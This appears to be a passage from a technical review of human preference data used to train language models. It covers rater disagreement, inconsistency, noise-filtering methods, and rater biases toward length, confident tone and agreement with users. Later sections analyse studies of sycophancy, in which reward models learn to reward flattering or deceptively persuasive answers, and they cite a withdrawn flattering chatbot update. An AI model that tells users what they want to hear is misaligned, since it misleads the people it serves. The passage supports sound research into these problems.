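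Reasonable people could prefer either response in each of these two cases. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it mostly depends on the person's taste. Another user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described the server's strengths, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

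Errors appeared in only 14% and 24% of the contested pairs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences. The error category covers faults in the outputs, which some raters miss or consider less serious, but not careless clicks. If a distracted rater picks the wrong response and the two responses differ in length, a reader looking for the cause could easily attribute the disagreement to length. The study therefore shows that most contested pairs offer a sensible reason to disagree, but not that raters disagreed for that reason. Even so, it makes the common practice of treating all disagreement as noise very hard to defend.

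### Reward models don't recognise contested pairs

A reward model should give two outputs similar scores if raters are split over which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, do this. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every rater's choice.

The models produced similar score gaps between the two responses whether raters disagreed or agreed about a pair. Training on every rater's choice made the predictions less confident overall but did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, the average predicted chance that a rater would pick the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67% for pairs with strong agreement, and from 66% to 58% for pairs that most raters called a tie.

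Single-score reward models fail a simple test of whether they can tell contested pairs from settled ones. The test picks one pair of each kind at random and labels the pair with the smaller gap in scores as contested. Random guessing would be right half the time, but this method was right only 40% to 49% of the time with the single-score models, including two large public ones. One possible explanation is that contested pairs often differ in conspicuous ways, such as length or whether the system refuses. A model that has learned which feature usually wins will then predict a clear winner, even though many people prefer the other response.

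Reward models that predict a range of scores did better. The researchers changed the mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues to also learn from ties and the strength of each preference. This raised the success rate from 55% to 62% on MultiPref and from 57% to 58% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted how raters would spread their votes over the five helpfulness scores reached 65% on HelpSteer2. A developer who used such a model to find contested pairs would still misclassify many of them.

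Language models used as judges have the same weakness. One widely used judging method named a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs, about the same as the 73% for settled ones. This penalises a system that deliberately asks for clarification or refuses whenever some users would want it to. When people disagreed about whether a response that complied was better than one that refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

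### Who the raters are

The best-known datasets come from small groups of people. OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They had passed a test of how well they recognised harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. More than 96% of the text they worked with was in English. At Anthropic, about 20 US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk had produced roughly 80% of the data when Bai and colleagues reviewed their contributors.

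An optional survey of raters on the 2020 summarisation project found that 62% were women, 43% were white and 24% were Southeast Asian. The exact percentages are consistent with only 21 respondents. Stiennon and colleagues describe their raters as varied in nationality, age and education, but more likely to be white and American.

A reward model trained on data from so few people could learn their personal quirks. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by dividing their raters into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training, so the quirks of particular raters made only a small difference. But all five groups came from the same two recruiters and had passed the same test, and people the recruiters never reached could differ from them much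 more.

The raters also hadn't written the requests, so they had to infer what the user wanted. They then had to apply OpenAI's priorities, which changed during the project. For the training data, raters put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful. In the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same rater could therefore give opposite answers to the same question just because the instructions had changed.

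Larger surveys have tried to reach a wider public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of conversations with 21 language models. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied more than the responses of 21 language models did. Adding raters can't make up for the models' narrower range of responses, because people can't express a preference for a kind of answer they aren't shown.

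Sample size still matters for small groups. Even if OpenAI had drawn its 40 raters at random, it would have had a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A random sample of 1,500 would contain about 30 people from that group, but they may still have no influence if training treats their choices as mistakes.

### Filtering out doubtful choices

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence choices to reduce noise made their reward model less accurate, even though those choices improved it less than confident ones did. Raters stated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and each rater's cutoff was the confidence level at which their choices matched the researchers' choices 80% of the time. Dropping the raters who agreed least with others didn't help either.

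This makes sense if the errors are random, because choices that are right only 60% of the time still push the scores in the right direction on balance. For the same reason, the team usually collected only one choice per comparison. Three votes on one pair of summaries give one answer that is right about 92% of the time, while one vote on each of three pairs gives three answers that are each right about 83% of the time.

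Filtering is more clearly useful in testing. The team kept only confident choices in the data it used to select the best reward model, because a test with fewer wrong answers makes it easier to tell good models from bad ones. But such a test also contains fewer of the cases that people find hard to decide.

Filtering out pairs that raters disagree on does the most harm to minority views. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to restore them to study why people disagreed. A majority vote has a similar effect, because it removes a preference held by one rater in four from the data. Filtering by raters' own confidence does less harm, since people in a minority may be just as sure of their choices as everyone else.

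### Weighting raters by reliability

A less drastic remedy keeps every choice but trusts some raters more than others. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, developed a version for DPO and similar training methods. They assume that each comparison has one true preference, and that each rater reports it with a fixed probability η, the rater's reliability. The method estimates the probability w that a given choice is correct:

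w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the probability of the rater's choice under the current policy's implied scores. Training then treats the comparison as a vote of weight w for the rater's choice and a vote of weight 1 − w for the opposite one. Each rater's new reliability is the average of w over all their choices, and the process repeats.

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.8 chooses an output that has only a 10% chance of being better, according to the policy's scores. The formula gives w = 0.31, so the choice counts mostly as evidence for the rejected output. If the rater's reliability were 0.95, w would be 0.68 and the choice would still count in favour of the chosen output.

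This works well for a rater who clicks at random or has misread the instructions, but the formula cannot distinguish such a person from someone with unusual preferences. If the rater in the example always disagrees with the policy's scores to the same degree, one full update lowers the reliability from 0.8 to 0.31, and a second lowers it to 0.05. Training would then treat nearly every choice this person makes as a vote for the opposite. (In practice, the method updates reliability more gradually.) Someone who disagrees with the majority on only one subject would keep a high overall reliability, but the method would still mostly reverse their choices on that subject if the policy's scores strongly favoured the majority's view.

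Cao and colleagues prove that the method can recover each rater's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's predictions already match the true preferences. In experiments with two language models, the method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chatbot responses, by up to seven percentage points. Because that test applies a single standard, it can't show whether some users are now worse off. They also report clear gains on MultiPref, the same dataset in which Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement to taste and unclear requests. The two papers rely on incompatible assumptions about those disagreements, and a higher average score can't show which is right.

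*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, also estimates how reliable each rater is, and gives more weight to pairs on which raters agree. It reports better results than widely used training methods. Reducing the weight of a contested pair is gentler than reversing a choice, but it gives raters on both sides less influence. The policy still has to respond to requests on the contested subject, and its behaviour then depends more on what it learned from pairs that everyone agreed about.

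### Training that ignores inconsistent labels

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which looks for labels that don't fit those of similar outputs and doesn't require knowing who made each choice. The method represents each prompt and response as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It then matches labels in the data to the reward model's predictions for nearby texts. The developer sets the share of the data that must be matched, and training ignores whatever fits worst.

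They tested it on three existing datasets, treating the original labels as correct and deliberately reversing some of the training labels. On HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, the reward model's average squared error on unaltered test data was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the error was 0.057, compared with 0.089. Policies trained against the improved reward model also scored somewhat higher on safety tests judged by another language model.

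These experiments show that the method can find known errors, but not what it does to a minority view, because the researchers created the errors themselves and none reflected real disagreement. The best share of data to keep was roughly the share of labels that hadn't been reversed, which developers don't know for real data. If a developer guessed that 20% of the labels were wrong when 20% of people actually had a different preference, the method could discard exactly those people's labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than incorrect ones.

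Cleanlab, a program that estimates labelling errors, flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset, HH-RLHF, as possibly wrong, compared with under 4% in HelpSteer. The 39% doesn't measure how often raters disagreed or made mistakes, because a response in HH-RLHF is "chosen" or "rejected" only relative to the other response in its pair. A decent response that lost to an excellent one can look mislabelled beside a similar response that beat a terrible one, even if both raters chose correctly.

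### Looking for patterns among dissenters

Before giving less weight to raters who often disagree with the majority, a developer can check whether those raters agree with one another. If two raters each disagree with the majority in 17% of comparisons through unrelated mistakes, both will disagree with it in about 3% of comparisons. If they share a view, both could disagree with it in up to 17%. Hard or misleading comparisons can also cause shared mistakes, so frequent overlap is only a reason to look more closely. The check requires several raters per comparison and a record of who chose what, but many projects collect only one choice per comparison.

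Better questions can also reduce disagreement without discarding anyone's answer. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to propose a correction, instead of choosing the best of several flawed ones. Two raters may disagree about which flaw is worst but still agree that each has found a real one. For differences of taste, such as how long the answer about necklaces should be, a developer can leave the choice to the user or train a personalised reward model.

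## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Two raters who disagree may each have a firm view, but when one rater gives two different answers to the same question, it is unclear which answer, if either, a reward model should learn. Most preference datasets record each rater's choice only once, so they can't be used to measure how often this happens. Psychologists and political scientists have studied the problem for about sixty years, mostly with surveys and gambles.

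### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, a person's answer in one interview hardly predicted their answer in the next. Answers four years apart differed no more than answers two years apart, whereas they would have differed more if people had slowly changed their minds. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on these issues and picked an answer more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

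In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between a gamble with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. The same people also named a price for each gamble separately. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, so the form of the question reversed their ranking.

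The wording of a question can affect answers as much as its form. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the first group, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, only 22% preferred the certain one. The groups contained different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording must have determined many of the answers.

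Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argued that people often construct a preference while answering a question, from whatever considerations it brings to mind, rather than recalling one they already had. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference rests on real reasons, but the person may think of different reasons the next time they are asked.

### Similar prompts with different scores

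In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in two public datasets. One was PRISM, the international survey in which people rated chatbot responses. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful).

Neither dataset was designed to test consistency, so the team searched for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no rater saw the same prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 of 683 PRISM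 pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

These percentages don't measure how often raters contradict themselves. In PRISM, only the prompts had to match. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different responses, as raters should. The paper's appendix reports that 54.9% of a much larger pool of PRISM pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. That rate is nearly the same at thresholds of 0.6 and 1, which suggests that it mostly reflects differences between responses.

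The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs one request is more harmful by the researchers' criteria. For example, one request asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. If a rater scores the second request 20 points higher, the result counts toward the 35.7% even though the researchers expected that difference. According to the appendix, this happened in 27% of the 392 observations on those four pairs, so about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results were in the expected direction.

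### The 44 identical responses

A stricter test in PRISM used only cases in which the same person had rated the same model's response to the same prompt more than once. The scores in the resulting 44 pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs into four classes.

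| Class | Pairs | Average difference | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A correct answer about the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
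| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The same rater could find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. The rater who gave 47 to a repeated question probably hadn't read it.

The examples are striking, but they can't show how common the problem is, because the team selected pairs whose scores differed and the paper doesn't report how many identical responses received similar scores. The pairs may also come from fewer than 44 people, since one person's three ratings of the same greeting would form three pairs. The filters didn't require the earlier conversation to be the same, and a person might reasonably like a greeting less the third time they see it.

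The classification depends on the researchers' judgement. They decided that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 pairs with such generic content as non-attitudes. They cite the close match between content and class as evidence for their classification, but they had based the classification partly on content.

### When errors lean one way

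Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs are essentially the same request in different words, so they are a better test of framing. In these pairs, the two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of observations and by more than 30 in 16.7%.

| Subject of both requests | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
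| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large differences are about equally common for the app and the reactor. The app scores moved in both directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out in the average, as they would with random error. The scores might have varied as much if the wording had stayed the same. But for the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points. One person scored the first version 100 and the second 0.

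Suppose a rater's score is h + b + e, where h is the score the request should get, b is a bias that the wording causes in every rater, and e is a random error. Averaging over n raters reduces the typical random error from σ to σ/√n. If σ is 20 points, averaging five raters' scores reduces this error to 8.9 points, and averaging 500 reduces it to 0.9. But if b is −15, it lowers the average by 15 points however many raters there are.

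Comparisons have the same weakness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which shoppers preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position. Suppose a rater would choose output A over B 60% of the time if position had no effect, and an output's log odds of being chosen rise by 0.5 on the right and fall by 0.5 on the left. She picks A 71% of the time when it is on the right but only 48% when it is on the left. If developers put A on each side equally often, she picks it 59% of the time, and the reward model learns roughly the right preference. They can't remove the effect of a response's wording this way, because the wording is part of what she judges.

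### Do inconsistent raters judge harm more leniently?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that errors in harm ratings tend to be lenient. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency measure and found that the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. They say that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts.

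If this is right, more raters won't fix the problem. Suppose consistent raters rate a request's harmfulness at 56 on average and inconsistent raters rate it at 43. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 49.5, so a developer who counts anything above 50 as harmful would let the request through. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only bring the measured average closer to 49.5.

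Li and colleagues measured inconsistency without using repeated judgements. They grouped requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variance of random sets of the same person's scores. But they had deliberately included requests of very different severity, so someone who reserves high scores for the worst requests involving children looks less consistent than someone who gives all of them a 90. This could explain at least part of the link with leniency.

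Lenient raters may also hold a settled view. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, though personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove raters with a higher threshold for harm as well as careless ones.

Filtering also has a smaller effect than the headline numbers imply. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the majority judgements, the appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from consistent raters changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from inconsistent raters changed it for 11. Together that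 is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine the two counts. Changed results were also fairly likely in this dataset, since 64% of its prompts came from the middle of the harm scale.

### Inattention and ordinary random choice

A simpler explanation for many inconsistent answers is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks. This doesn't rule out inattention, because people can pass a check and still hurry through a greeting that doesn't seem to matter.

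Another explanation is that people choose with some randomness, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it. The team accepts this explanation for many constructed preferences, but argues that non-attitudes need different treatment because they contain no information. The team also argues that framing effects can train a reward model to respond to the wrong features.

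The argument is stronger for framing than for non-attitudes. If raters have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, their choices push the scores equally in both directions, and the reward model learns to score the greetings about the same. This is sensible, but the developer has paid for comparisons that give no information about people's values. Random choices do more damage when the difference between the outputs matters, because they make a real preference look weaker.

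Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters would improve one. Wu trained two sizes of reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons after randomly reversing some of the choices. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap between scores had halved in the smaller model by the time 16% were reversed, and in the larger model by 33%.

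Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, the gap between their scores is 1.39. Reversing a random fifth of the choices lowers 80% to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and almost halves the gap, to 0.75. A still scores higher, so a test that checks only the order would not detect the change.

The effect of errors also depends on which pairs they affect. When Wu reversed the 30% of choices with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its ranking on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the 30% with the largest gaps were reversed. But reversing every close choice is a much harsher test than ordinary inconsistency, because raters who guess on close pairs still pick the better output about half the time.

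### Repeating the same comparison

The most direct evidence on comparisons comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which used remembered details about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same 75 pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer for 51 pairs (68%).

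Participants had used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. When they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again 73.9% of the time (34 of 46 cases), compared with 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance, though it is plausible that people repeat strong preferences more often. The overall figure is uncertain by at least 11 percentage points in either direction.

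Even so, 68% is a low rate of self-agreement for people judging answers to their own questions. They didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. The result is slightly less bad than it looks because raters could also call a tie, so random answers would match less than half the time.

Ignoring ties, two different kinds of rater would repeat their answers 68% of the time. One favours a particular answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The other has a firm preference in 36% of pairs and chooses at random in the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish them, since both would give three matching answers 52% of the time. With four answers, all would match 41% of the time for the first rater and 44% for the second. A few repeats can therefore show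 how unstable the answers are, but not whether a rater has a weak preference or none at all.

Pooled preferences can be stable even when individual ones are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each. The reliability was 0.966 without advertising labels and 0.975 with them, so random error has little effect on the benchmark's averages. A bias shared by all raters would not lower the reliability, because it would appear in both halves.

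There is less evidence on order and fatigue. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers, with different students seeing each order. Its measure of instability was 0.145 for easy pairs and 0.332 for hard ones. This measure combines order effects with ordinary disagreement between students, so it doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves.

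*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked the quality of raters' work over long sessions and had them repeat 10% of their examples after a week. It reports that raters who could express hesitation took 15.7% less time than raters who made a plain choice, and that the quality of their work declined less during sessions. Only five raters used each format, so some of the gap may come from differences between the raters.

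### What developers can change

Lambert reports that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between two answers with nearly the same content. In such cases, a tie option lets people report that they have no preference. Participants in the memory study marked 18% of their pairs as ties. But raters may also use ties to avoid difficult comparisons, which are often the ones developers most need answered.

Strength scales could help developers give unstable choices less influence, if the pattern in the memory study holds up. That study tested its reward model only on "much better" choices for this reason. Weak choices may still be worth keeping for training, since Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding low-confidence ones made their reward model less accurate. Lambert notes that researchers have hardly studied how small changes to the interface affect people's choices.

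Giving raters some items twice measures their consistency directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to notice someone who answers at random, but a rater who gives the same answer 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats. A high score also doesn't show that a rater understood the task, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the developer meant something else.

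Wu found that asking raters to explain their choices can be an unreliable safeguard. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

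The experiment shows that a fluent explanation of a choice, written afterwards, is weak evidence that the person made that choice, let alone for the reason given. It doesn't show that 91% of preferences were arbitrary, because participants had already chosen before the swap. Some may have trusted the website more than their own memory. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test whether this makes their choices more stable.

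## What sways raters besides quality: controlled experiments

If raters share a bias toward long answers, collecting more comparisons will only reinforce the bias in a reward model. To measure this kind of bias, researchers have to separate its effect from that of quality. They can change a single feature of an output, such as its tone, and see whether raters' choices change too. They can also use questions with known answers and count how often raters pick a wrong answer. Some of the best-known results come from looking for patterns in comparisons that raters have already made. This method is weaker because the longer answer in a comparison may also be the better one.

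### Length

Stiennon and colleagues adjusted their results for length after the fact and estimated that it explained about a third of their larger policy's advantage over the imitation model. They didn't lengthen any summary while keeping its content fixed, so the estimate can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the information in the extra words. Raters also scored coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the trained policies improved most on coverage, which suggests some of the extra length was useful. The 48-token limit also left little room for padding.

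Chatbot answers have more room to grow longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with three preference datasets: one from human raters, one from upvotes on a technical forum and one from a language model. Training made the outputs longer in all three cases. They then grouped outputs by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the average score rose within each band, since length can't explain that increase.

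They also tried training without a reward model, using 1 − |length/L − 1| as the reward, where L is a target length. For WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open questions, L was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length scored 1 and a 78-token answer scored 0.5, regardless of content. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the trained policy's outputs to the starting policy's.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average tokens before and after training | Score increase not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length only |
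| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | Human raters | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Language model | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The judges were language models imitating raters, and they may favor long answers themselves, so the results don't show that the reward models had learned only length. The longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the WebGPT comparisons, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained on length. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

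The experiment is stronger evidence about reward models than about people. In all three datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the training data so that length no longer predicted which answer was preferred, this correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

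Length seems to matter less in Anthropic's public comparisons. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) measured length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt in that data. They report that each feature alone had only a weak effect, though combinations influenced what the reward models learned.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters look for errors in 900 outputs and another group rate the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the text in the prompt lowered it much less.

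The study also included some outputs that answered a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. They may have formed a bad overall impression and then found faults to match it.

To test the effect of tone, the team instructed five language models to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language, or in complex language. Raters looked for errors in the outputs without seeing the instruction, and the team carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

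| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresented prompt, raters | Misrepresented prompt, researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the fewest factual errors in the cautious answers, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but raters thought the cautious answers contained the most. In authoritative answers, raters reported factual errors about a tenth as often as the researchers did.

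The sample is small. The researchers' percentages for factual errors are consistent with 6 of 48 cautious outputs, 12 of 59 ordinary ones and 14 of 57 authoritative ones, so the difference between the authoritative and ordinary outputs may be due to chance. The gap between the researchers and the raters is much too large to be chance, but the researchers were testing their own hypothesis and admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

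The cautious answers also got the lowest quality ratings, but the experiment can't show whether raters dislike stated uncertainty, because the instruction also changed what the models said. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. Anyone who wanted the recipe would mark this down, whatever they think of uncertainty. A cleaner test would add "I'm not certain" to an otherwise identical recipe. Raters can also learn to reward caution. The InstructGPT team suspected that its instructions to raters had this effect after its model hedged about a cannonball hitting a pumpkin.

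Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all outputs. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that tone raised the quality ratings. The models date from 2023, so their error rates shouldn't be taken as typical of current systems. A confident tone may still mislead raters when errors are rarer, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

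### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to look for its origin. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features.

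The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

A preference of six percentage points among raters can have a large effect once a policy trains on the reward model's score. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 56% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer's score is 0.24 higher. If the KL penalty's coefficient, β, is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting policy's odds of writing the agreeing answer by about 11. A policy that agreed 10% of the time before training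 would then agree 55% of the time.

These comparisons weren't designed to isolate agreement, so the researchers also ran a test with known right answers. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision, and had a language model write one paragraph correcting each belief and another arguing for it. Five raters judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. The raters weren't allowed to look anything up.

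Raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, and it scored the false paragraph above the correction 45% of the time for the hardest group of misconceptions. It also scored the false paragraph above a bare "I don't think that's right" for 95% of the misconceptions. The 95% figure overstates the problem, because the denial gave no explanation and was compared with a full paragraph.

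The test was also designed to be hard. The researchers told the model to deceive its readers, generated 4,096 paragraphs for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They don't describe doing the same for the corrections. Difficulty was the probability that Claude 2 gave to the misconception being true, so any true statements wrongly included in the list would probably have been in the hardest group. The researchers acknowledge that there may be a few. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment measures whether false arguments persuade people, not whether people like hearing that they are right. On the latter question, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

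The newest evidence suggests that raters' overall preference for agreement is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each response in three public datasets agreed with the user. The last column leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, when the two differ |
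| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. The researchers therefore also graded whether each user's claim was valid, and calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 4 in Community Alignment. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to reward agreement for a good reason, but it might then reward agreement whether or not the user's claim is valid.

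For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 3 points in HH-RLHF, −2 in Community Alignment and 23 in Chatbot Arena. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the two small differences could be due to chance, but the 23-point difference is hard to explain that way. When the stakes were high, the preference for agreement was about twice as strong in Chatbot Arena but nearly disappeared in HH-RLHF.

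The three datasets differ in who does the judging. Chatbot Arena voters are users who compare answers to their own prompts. The HH-RLHF raters were hired to choose as if they had written the request, and the Community Alignment survey was designed to study differing values. Plausibly, people are most pleased to hear conduct defended when it is their own, but the datasets also contain different prompts and models, so the comparison doesn't prove this. If it is right, developers who replace hired raters with votes from their own users will get more of this bias. This is relevant to cases like the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

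This study is observational, so an agreeable response may win for some reason other than its agreeableness. The study also depends on the language model's grades, although these matched the majority judgment of three researchers on 92% of 299 test responses.

### Whether reward models exaggerate these biases

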